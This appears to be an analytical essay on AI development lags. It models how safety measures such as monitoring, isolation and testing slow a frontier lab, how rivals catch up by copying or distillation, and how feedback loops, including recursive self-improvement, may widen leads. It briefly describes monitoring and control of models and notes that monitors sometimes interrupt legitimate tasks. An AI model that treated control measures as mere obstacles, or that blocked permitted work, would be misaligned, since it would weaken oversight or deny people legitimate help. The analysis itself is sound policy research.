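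The 20% applies to the inference being monitored, not to OpenAI's whole research budget. If half of a developer's research compute goes to inference that needs monitoring, the overhead adds 10% to the total, and a developer with a fixed budget has to cut all its work other than monitoring by 9%. With λ = 0.5, that slows progress by about 5% at first and leaves a long-run lag of one month if inputs triple yearly. If all the compute needed monitoring, the cut would be 17% and the long-run lag two months. Both results are on the high side because they assume the developer loses the same share of its staff as of its compute.

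The slowdown from strong security against theft and sabotage is harder to estimate. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to bring AI systems to the highest of five security levels, which would protect them from the most capable states. He estimates that suitable data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and argues that the US government would have to lead their construction. He acknowledges a trade-off between speed and security but doesn't estimate how much speed would be lost.

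Nevo argues that developing secure hardware, software and buildings in advance need not delay any developer, but that companies will slow down if they then have to work with restricted access, isolated networks and vetted staff. He also warns that a company that invests heavily in security while its competitors do not will be at a disadvantage. Public funding would reduce the financial disadvantage, but researchers would still have to work under the restrictions.

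OpenAI, for example, required stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model, cut higher-risk workloads off from the internet and removed shared services that an attacker might exploit. Engineers only have to do much of this work once, when they rebuild the environment. Slower access to data, extra approvals and harder debugging would be permanent, and there is no published estimate of how much they reduce research output.

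Safety tests also differ in how much delay they cause. Many add little if the developer runs them while it prepares a release. But when tests must finish before training can continue, as OpenAI's did in September, all work that depends on the result has to wait. How long it waits depends partly on what the tests find, so a developer can't plan for the delay as it can for monitoring.

Safety measures can make a model less useful as well as slow its development. In an internal test of browser vulnerabilities, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the newer model was nevertheless less useful for permitted cybersecurity work, because OpenAI had tightened its default restrictions. A security researcher might therefore find GPT-6.2 Astra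 worse than its predecessor even if it scores higher on a capability index. OpenAI has also said that its monitors sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

### How the tax changes as AI becomes more capable

The calculations so far hold the diverted share constant, but the share a developer needs to divert may change with the capability of its models. In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed treating the safety tax as a function of capability instead of a single number. A tax that is modest on average could then be very high for a period.

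OpenAI's rules already follow this pattern. In August it required its new monitoring for all RL training and tool-based evaluation of models at least as capable as its Sol models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it extended the requirement to every use of the model with tools. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that reached the High level for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. Before expanding internal use of the model, OpenAI ran more tests, strengthened the isolation of its research environments and built a central system that can stop the model's tasks, according to Infobae. This kind of delay may set a developer back more than other delays, because it keeps the newest model away from the researchers who could use it to build the next one.

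The tax may also fall. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. It also argues that an automated researcher could work on alignment as well as capabilities. If AI systems took over enough of the work, a developer could do more safety research with fewer people. But the systems would still use compute, and someone would have to check whether their safety work could be trusted.

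If a developer diverts a growing share of its inputs to safety, its lag no longer has a fixed limit. With inputs tripling each year, the long-run lag is 2.4 months at a 20% diversion, 7.6 months at 50%, and 25 months at 90%. A developer that had to go from 20% to 90% would eventually fall nearly two years further behind if its rivals did not do the same. The lag would take time to build up, so a brief peak in diversion would set the developer back much less than a long one.

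If every developer has to slow down for safety work at the same level of capability, the leader slows down first. Its rivals gain on it while it does this work, then slow down when they reach the same level, so the leader's loss is temporary. The loss becomes lasting if the followers skip the safety work, or if they can do it with less delay because the leader has published its methods. No one has published a measurement of how much the required safety work slows developers at different levels of capability.

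## What lets a slower developer catch up?

A developer that falls behind can use what its rivals have already found. It can read their papers, hire their staff, study their products or download a model close to the frontier. All of these keep its lag below the s × t of the basic case. Most of the evidence comes from Chinese companies and from developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. The two groups largely overlap, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best US models are closed.

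### How knowledge reaches a follower

A slower developer can catch up by using published research, and this is the easiest route to trace. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each piece of text to what came before, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. DeepSeek developed a version called sparse attention that needs less computation because it processes only the most relevant parts. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, built sparse attention into its own model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai then modified the method for GLM-5.2 to reduce the computation further. Z.ai could spend its time improving sparse attention instead of inventing it. But OpenAI and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's papers too, so a publication narrows the gap only if it contains something the leaders already knew.

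A release also shows rivals what is possible, even if the developer explains nothing about its methods. OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek R1 reached several of the same benchmark scores 4.3 months later. By then DeepSeek knew that training a model to reason at length would improve its performance, which OpenAI had to discover for itself. How much time this saved is unknown, because DeepSeek also had its own ideas. Followers now predict when they will match a leader's model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* quotes Z.ai's founder as predicting an open-weight match for Claude Fable before the first quarter of 2027. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the forecast implies a lag of less than seven months, though it was also good publicity for Z.ai.

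Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. In 2026 Noam Shazeer reportedly left Google DeepMind to lead architecture research at OpenAI. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google had paid $2.7 billion to recruit him 22 months earlier. China also gains from where researchers choose to work. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there, and more of them now stay to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Nobody has measured how many months a hire takes off a developer's lag.

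Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, is the most disputed channel. A follower sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and any reasoning it can see, and trains its own model to reproduce them. The follower can't start until it has access to the stronger model, and its own model mainly learns things the stronger one can already do. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes a widespread belief that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of them deny it.

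Distillation is most useful in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from very large datasets. A developer can gain a lot at that stage. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 with the same base model, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. This doesn't show that Z.ai distilled another developer's model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers other explanations for how Chinese developers keep up: they target fewer uses than OpenAI and Anthropic, the flagship GLM models handle only text, and Chinese companies can increasingly buy data for reinforcement learning.

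Open-weight models save a follower the cost of initial training. DW reports that Chinese companies have favoured them partly because US export controls keep the best chips out of their reach. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.2 allows commercial use, so any company with a worse model could switch to it and continue from there. A developer willing to do that need never be much further behind the frontier than the best open-weight model. US companies that don't want to depend on Chinese models have other options, including two American releases from October 2026 covered in PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. A developer only two months behind the frontier gains little from any of these models, because its own is probably better.

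As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on the ECI, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, but labels that estimate speculative. The ratio also depends heavily on which model is compared with Kimi K2.5. By the same estimates, xAI's Grok 4 took 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower.

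Running costs have fallen too. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute compared the cost of cybersecurity tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could both solve reliably. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. But leaders also learn to do the same work more cheaply. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar capability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Lower costs help a follower reach a given capability but don't necessarily shorten its lag, because a leader can use such savings to train a better model.

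### How far behind are the followers?

Estimates of the lag range from about three months to more than a year. They use different tests and different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

| Models and tests | Measured by | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, ECI | Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 on average |
| Open-weight models, ECI | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
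| Chinese models, ECI | Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 16 benchmarks | CAISI | April 2026 | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | AISI | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Open-weight models, nine public benchmarks | analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Open-weight models, eight private benchmarks | analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 |

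The last two rows differ only in the tests used. For each benchmark, the lag is the number of months between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open-weight model to do so. Developers can tune their models to public tests or accidentally train on the questions, but they can't easily do either with questions they have never seen.

CAISI found a similar difference for a single model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The model looked about two months behind the US frontier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's own selection, which includes unpublished tests. GPT-5.5 outscored V4 Pro by 96% to 90% on a public set of science questions and by 78% to 44% on an unpublished software engineering test.

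The private results may overstate the lag somewhat. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and hosting faults can lower the scores. Even so, for work that differs from the public tests, the lag is probably closer to eight months than four.

Open-weight models' lag in cybersecurity seems to have narrowed since 2025. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In its 2026 tests, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks and one almost seven months old on long simulated attacks. Epoch's later result, for GLM-5.3, comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't indicate whether open-weight models will match the large jumps of April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

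### Why an eight-point gap became a four-month lag

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 ECI points below the frontier. Epoch AI found that the frontier advances 14 points a year. At that rate, the gap would equal a lag of 6.9 months, but Epoch reported a lag of four months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch's lenient rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If an open-weight model beats an earlier frontier model in at least 5% of those recalculations, Epoch counts it as having caught up. A model can therefore score several points lower and still count as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the frontier model's, the average lag rose to six months. The 8-point gap is one score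 subtracted from another, so the rule doesn't affect it.

Models also arrive in steps, whereas converting score gaps to time at 14 points a year assumes smooth progress. On 23 April 2026, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the edition of the index that Epoch used for this comparison, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The gap of 7.8 points converts to 6.6 months. But the first model to score above 151.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, and counting from that date gives a lag of 5.1 months. If Kimi counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored less than two points higher, the lag starts with GPT-5.2 in December and is 4.4 months.

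The same mismatch appears in the result for 2023 to 2025, when open-weight models trailed by an average of 3.5 months, which Epoch rounds to three, and 7 points. The rise to four months in 2026 is weak evidence that they fell further behind, because the earlier average has a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch calculated it differently.

### Adding copying to the lag equation

Suppose a developer recovers its lag at a rate k per year by copying, buying or learning what its rivals have found. The lag then changes at this rate:

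dL/dt = s − kL

In this equation, s is the slowdown in the developer's own research, before it copies anything, and kL is the progress it gains by copying. A developer that has only just fallen behind has little to copy, so its lag grows almost as fast as in the basic case. As the lag grows, so does the amount to copy, until the two terms cancel out and the lag settles at:

L = s / k

If the developer starts level with its rivals, its lag after t years is (s/k) × (1 − e^(−kt)). The table gives this lag in months for an assumed k of 0.5 a year. All figures calculated from the equation are illustrative.

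| Slowdown in own research | After 1 year | After 3 years | Long run | After 3 years without copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 2.4 | 4.7 | 6 | 9 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 9.3 | 12 | 18 |

Copying makes little difference in the first year but roughly halves the lag by the third. At k = 0.5, the gap between the lag and its limit halves every 17 months. Once the lag reaches that limit, the developer progresses as fast as its rivals even though its own research is still slower, so estimating the slowdown from its releases would give zero.

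The lag from a one-off delay also shrinks over time. Seventeen months after a two-month pause, the developer would be only one month behind. Copying also shortens the lag from a constant diversion of inputs. In the previous section, a 20% diversion eventually left the developer 2.4 months behind. If the developer also copies at k = 0.5, that lag falls to about 1.3 months.

A frontier developer that slows down may have a lower k than a Chinese follower. Distilling its rivals' models would violate their terms of service, and open-weight models are usually behind its own, so it would have to rely mainly on published research, new staff and what it can infer from its rivals' products. But it has the compute and expertise to reproduce an idea quickly. k may also shrink as a follower gets closer, if the follower copies the easiest things first.

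### What happens when the leader slows down?

Now suppose the leader slows its own research by a fraction s, and its followers, without copying, would be a fraction d slower than the leader at its former pace. The lead settles at:

lead = (d − s) / k

The lead is measured in years of progress at the leader's former pace. A seven-month lead, the average US lead over China in Epoch's data, implies that d is 29% if k is 0.5. If the leader then slows by 10%, its lead shrinks to 4.6 months.

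The lead stops shrinking because the followers slow down too. As the lead shrinks, they have less to copy, and eventually their overall pace also falls by 10%. After three years, the slowdown has set the leader back by 3.6 months and the followers by 1.7 months.

The followers slow down only if they have no other leader to copy. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic are close together, so if one slows down, Chinese developers can learn from the other. With the same k for everyone, the slowed company's lead over the Chinese developers still settles at 4.6 months, because it can copy its faster rival too. But the Chinese developers lose no time. To slow them down, all the leading companies would have to slow down together.

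How much a leader can slow down before its followers catch up depends on how heavily they rely on copying. The next table shows the results for different values of k, with the same seven-month starting lead.

| k per year | Followers' own shortfall (d) | Lead after leader slows by 10% | Lead after leader slows by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15% | 2.2 months | none: followers overtake |
| 0.5 | 29% | 4.6 months | 1.0 month |
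| 1 | 58% | 5.8 months | 4.0 months |

The leader has room to slow down if followers depend on copying it, because they would be slow without it. The same seven-month lead offers much less protection if followers do most of the research themselves. The lead disappears once s reaches d. Beyond that point, the followers move ahead and the former leader copies them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, and should keep that lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that people in Washington told her stricter export controls and measures against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

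Export controls slow followers' own progress, which raises d in the equation, while measures against distillation lower k. Both changes lengthen the lead, but only a higher d increases the slowdown that a leader can sustain indefinitely without losing its lead. A lower k still helps with a temporary slowdown, because the leader starts further ahead and its lead shrinks more slowly towards its new level.

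### Does a steady lag prove that followers are catching up?

A constant lag doesn't show that the developer behind is keeping up by copying, because the lag also stays constant if both developers progress equally fast and neither copies the other. If Chinese developers stay seven months behind American ones, they could be doing slower research and copying, or they could be matching the American pace unaided. In the second case, a leader that slowed by 10% would lose its seven-month lead in just under six years.

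The size of the lag is better evidence than its steadiness. 80,000 Hours puts China about six and a half months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute. The research equation in the previous section gives the lag that this difference would cause without copying. If compute were the only input and tripled every year in both countries, China would have as much compute as the United States had ln 16 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years earlier, and its models would eventually lag by the same amount.

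If research depends equally on compute and staff, and Chinese developers have just as many good researchers, the difference in total input is only fourfold. The expected lag is then 15 months if total input triples every year, which is still more than twice the measured lag and longer than the 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks. With λ = 0.5, copying would have to proceed at k = 0.6 a year to keep the lag at six and a half months, or at 1.2 if compute were the only input.

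Copying may not explain the whole difference. Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, so a national total may understate what they use. The 16-fold ratio also includes chips that serve customers, whereas the lag depends on research and training. A Chinese developer can also keep up on the benchmarks that matter to it with less work by concentrating on fewer uses. These explanations make k = 0.6 uncertain, but followers with so much less compute are unlikely to have kept within a year of the frontier without learning anything from the leaders.

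Changes in the lag could provide a second test. An unusually long lag should shrink back towards its normal level if followers copy, but persist if they progress at the leader's rate without copying. Epoch AI found that the Chinese lag reached 14 months just before a Chinese model caught up with GPT-4 in May 2024, and was much shorter afterwards. Much of this apparent catch-up comes from how Epoch measures the lag. The best American models had improved little in the year after GPT-4, so a Chinese model that matched GPT-4 also matched much more recent American models, and the measured lag fell by months at once.

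Open-weight models once closed the gap with closed models entirely. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. This is poor evidence that copying a leader takes little compute, because Epoch estimates that Meta used about 40% more training compute than Anthropic had used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

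### What would secrecy do to the catch-up rate?

A leader can close some of the channels through which slower developers learn from it, but not others. It can stop publishing its methods, hide its models' reasoning and block customers who appear to be distilling its models. It can't easily stop its staff from leaving. It also can't sell a model without revealing what the model can do, so it would have to keep the model to itself to conceal that a capability is possible.

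Leading developers began to close more of these channels in autumn 2026. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and hiding models' reasoning has made copying harder. Over the same period, the US government tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to such chips. Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to about nine months, from between three and six, if distillation becomes much harder.

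In the equation, a 4.5-month lag would double if k fell from 0.5 to 0.25, or if d rose from 19% to 38%. Distillation defences lower k and chip controls raise d, so it would be impossible to tell from the lag alone which of them worked. A better test would compare followers that lost access to distillation or chips, but not both. DeepSeek, for example, is moving to Huawei's chips, which US export rules do not cover in the same way, but it still faces the distillation defences.

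Even if a follower with a 19% shortfall could no longer copy anything, its lag would grow by only 2.3 months a year, so it would take two years to double from 4.5 months to nine. If the measured lag doubled within a few months, the more likely causes would be a large release by a leader, a delayed release by a follower or a change in the tests. Tom's Hardware notes that Artificial Analysis, which publishes one of the main model rankings, recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models do worse.

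The secrecy of its closest rivals matters more for a frontier developer that slows down. At k = 0.25, a 10% slowdown leads to a lag of 4.8 months instead of 2.4, and a 50% slowdown leads to a lag of two years instead of one. A developer that diverts researchers to safety therefore loses less ground when its rivals publish their capability research than when they keep it secret.

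## When does a lag feed on itself?

Copying helps a slower developer catch up with its rivals, but a lag can also make it fall further behind. In the commercial loop, weaker models bring in less revenue, which pays for less compute and fewer staff. In the research loop, weaker models give less help to the researchers building the next ones. If either loop is strong enough, a small slowdown can grow into a large lag, even after the developer returns to full effort.

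### Does falling behind cost revenue and compute?

For the commercial loop to work, a lag has to reduce revenue, and lower revenue has to reduce research. Some evidence suggests that revenue falls steeply with distance from the frontier. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $105 billion in August 2026. The last known figure for every other company that specialises in developing models was below $1 billion. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, although the best Chinese models are only months behind. Lower prices and freely available model weights probably explain part of that difference.

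OpenAI and Anthropic are the best test of the whole loop because neither has a profitable parent company to pay for its research. In 2025 Anthropic had less revenue than OpenAI and, in Epoch AI's view, almost certainly much less compute. If having fewer resources always made a developer fall further behind, Anthropic should have lost ground.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, 2025 | $1bn rising to $9bn over the year | $13bn in August |
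| Annualised revenue, 2026 | $65bn at the end of July | over $40bn in August |
| Recent revenue growth | about 10 times a year | about 3.4 times a year |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | $6.7bn |
| Growth in compute spending | 4 times a year | 3 times a year |
| Compute spending, 2026 | nearly $10bn in the third quarter | about $50bn planned for the year |

The annualised figures come from You and Bye, and the revenue growth rates from a comparison by Epoch AI. Anthropic's quarterly revenue comes from its stock market filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The OpenAI figure is less certain because it comes from Forkast, which cites documents seen by Bloomberg. The table also overstates Anthropic's advantage, because when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and OpenAI records only its own share.

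Even so, the company with less money and compute overtook the other in sales. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough for many more customers around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than tripled in a quarter. Capability therefore seems to affect revenue strongly, but the capability that matters is at work customers will pay for. A company can lead at that work while trailing in compute or on a general capability index.

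OpenAI also lost business to developers well behind it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI cut prices on two recent models after corporate customers moved some tasks to cheaper Chinese models. So a developer near the frontier can lose revenue without falling behind.

Compute depends less directly on revenue, because investors pay in advance. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of which investors committed before the surge in revenue. Broadcom, which benefits when Anthropic uses more of the chips Broadcom helps make, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest,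 while a smaller portion without the guarantee, which is repaid last in a default, pays 8.5%.

Investors fund developers based on expected revenue, so a developer that falls behind could keep its funding for a while if they expect it to recover. If they don't, it could lose funding before it loses customers. Investors' confidence also depends on factors other than capability. In April 2026, for example, Axios linked weaker demand for OpenAI's shares to the company's heavy spending on compute.

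Compute also arrives long after a company orders it. Epoch AI expects lenders to have paid out about $24 billion of Anthropic's chip financing by summer 2027, more than a year and a half after the company announced its plan. A developer that falls behind today may therefore have plenty of compute next year and too little the year after. Anthropic has also rented compute at short notice, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames that spending for the company's return to an operating loss.

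If the difference in growth rates lasts, the lag keeps growing. Suppose two developers start with equal compute budgets, and one budget grows fourfold each year while the other grows threefold. After one year, the smaller budget equals what the larger one was 2.5 months earlier, and after two years the lag is five months. In the research equation introduced earlier, the long-run rate of progress is proportional to the growth rate of inputs, so a developer whose inputs all grew at the lower rate would eventually progress 21% more slowly. These figures are illustrative, because total compute spending also includes the cost of serving customers.

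Google DeepMind is less exposed to this loop than either company, since Google can pay for DeepMind's research with revenue from its other businesses. A compute shortage also protects slower developers, because if the leader cannot serve everyone who wants its model, some customers will have to buy from a company that is behind.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The research loop does not depend on customers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff used chatbots from 2023 to 2025 for tasks such as writing short pieces of code, which they copied into their own files. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's filing.

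That month Anthropic also introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and Claude can lead a task without speeding up the project it belongs to.

OpenAI's researchers have also come to rely on agents. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Epoch AI found that this spending had recently been doubling about every month. But the spending doesn't measure how much the agents speed up the researchers' progress.

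Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used this figure to try to estimate AI's effect on progress. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI speeds up nothing else, eight times as much code would make them √8, or about 2.83, times as productive. Other assumptions about how coding combines with the rest of their work give similar results. But the true figure could be below two if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or if people write code they barely need.

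Faster researchers still need chips for their experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes this formula:

speed of research and development = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

Redwood also assumes that better algorithms supply two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs supply the rest. Only the progress from algorithms speeds up when staff work faster. The table applies these assumptions to three estimates. The results for Redwood's guess and the overall speed for Kwa's estimate are illustrative calculations.

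| Estimate of staff speed | Staff | Research and development | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood's own guess | 1.55 times | 1.27 times | 1.18 times |
| Kwa, from code output | 2.83 times | 1.77 times | 1.51 times |
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 times | 2.15 times | 1.75 times |

Redwood doubts the survey result because Anthropic published almost nothing about how it asked the question. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's speedup of its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling. METR later estimated a factor of about 1.9 for Anthropic, which is higher than any figure in the last column, but that estimate refers to a newer internal model.

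Other evidence suggests that AI agents contribute less. METR gave six AI models a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The models started from an advanced version and could spend up to $10,000, but The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest to people. Human attention can also limit progress. Once Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code, people could not review it fast enough, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

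The research loop widens a lag only if the slower developer's models are less helpful for research, so the effect depends on how much more research help a developer gets from each extra point of capability. A developer may be able to use a rival's better model for ordinary coding, unless the rival refuses to sell to it or keeps its best model for internal use.

### Is the research loop strong enough to sustain itself?

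Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. In their model, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the added effort produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

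Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: the return to research, the ECI points gained from more efficient algorithms, and the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, or λ/β in the research equation. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which makes the return 1. They estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. Each extra point therefore has to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself.

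Each extra point a model scores now raises researchers' productivity by an estimated 9% or so. This estimate compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points less and gave engineers no clear benefit when it came out in February 2025. It assumes that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as the company's survey implies. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the feedback is probably weaker still. With Kwa's estimate of 1.77 times for research and development, the gain would be only 3.6% per point.

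The threshold is uncertain too. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than threefold to tenfold a year. If progress were tenfold and research effort still tripled, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Research effort may also have more than tripled, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

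Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Public capability scores might not give much warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. It also cautions that fast progress can have other causes.

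The threshold also determines whether a lag shrinks or grows. Suppose two developers have the same staff and compute, but one has slightly worse algorithms. Below the threshold, the ratio between their algorithms shrinks over time, because the developer behind has easier improvements left to find. Above it, the ratio grows, because better AI speeds the leader up more than harder problems slow it down. If the 9% estimate is right, the loop has a little over half the strength needed to reach the threshold.

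The commercial loop could supply some of the remaining feedback. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the research loop and the revenue loops add together, so several weak loops can produce an acceleration that none could sustain alone. They do not estimate the commercial loops. They note that AI companies' budgets still depend largely on investors' expectations, and that nobody has measured how those budgets respond to better models.

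### Combining feedback and catching up

Let f be the fraction by which a lag enlarges itself each year through both loops. Adding it to the equation with the catch-up rate k gives:

dL/dt = s + (f − k)L

If the developers start level, the lag after t years is:

L = s × (e^((f − k)t) − 1) / (f − k)

When f equals k, the two effects cancel and the lag is s × t. The table shows the lag in months for a 10% slowdown. Nobody has measured f or k for a frontier developer, so these values are illustrative.

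| f − k per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| +0.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 8.4 |

In the first year, the lags in the three cases differ by less than three weeks, which is far too little to detect in capability scores. By the third year, the largest lag is more than four times the smallest. The developer in the last row chose to work 10% more slowly, but after three years it is progressing 45% more slowly than its rivals, mostly because of the lag itself.

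If f exceeds k, the lag keeps growing even after the developer returns to full speed. At f − k = 0.5, a two-month pause leaves the developer nine months behind after three years. A developer that wants to slow down temporarily would then have to make up the lost time soon, because the longer it waits, the more extra work it needs to catch up.

Positive feedback also protects a developer that is ahead. At f − k = 0.5, the advantages of a 2.4-month lead exactly offset a 10% slowdown. With a longer lead, the developer's lead would keep growing despite the slowdown. With a two-month lead, it would stay ahead for 43 months instead of 20 in the basic case.

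The estimates of how much models help with research give a rough idea of f. A developer one month behind has models about 1.2 ECI points weaker than its rivals'. At 9% per point, its research effort is about 10% lower. If λ is 0.5 and algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, it progresses about 3% more slowly, which corresponds to an f of 0.4 a year. Kwa's lower estimate gives about 0.2. Both values cover only the research loop.

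With k at 0.5, neither value of f would make the lag grow without limit, but f could still make it much larger. The long-run lag is s / (k − f), so a 10% slowdown leads to a lag of 2.4 months if f is zero and a year if f is 0.4. The developer would take many years to fall a year behind, and after three years its lag would be 3.1 months.

By similar reasoning, the commercial loop could produce an f of 0.5 by itself only if a developer six months behind progressed 25% more slowly for lack of money. If λ is 0.5, it would need to have lost 44% of its research input to slow down that much. Anthropic's rise shows that a good product can reverse a disadvantage in resources, but it does not show how much input a developer with an uncompetitive product would lose.

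The equation works best for small lags. It treats every extra month of lag as equally harmful, whereas customers may ignore a small difference and then leave in large numbers once a rival's model can do work that theirs cannot. It also ignores the fact that a developer behind the frontier works on easier problems, which would have the same effect as a higher k. For f − k = 0.5 and a 10% slowdown, the equation breaks down at a lag of about 22 months, because the developer would have stopped improving by then.

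### What if AI does all the research?

Suppose AI systems take over all the research while a developer's supply of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. If research input rises in proportion to capability, the research equation becomes:

rate of progress = θ × A^(λ − β)

When λ is greater than β, the return to research is above 1 and each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, each doubling takes 16% less time. If the first takes four months, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 25 months. Real progress would hit some limit first, but capability could rise enormously before then. Economists call this an intelligence explosion. When the return is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before and the acceleration dies out.

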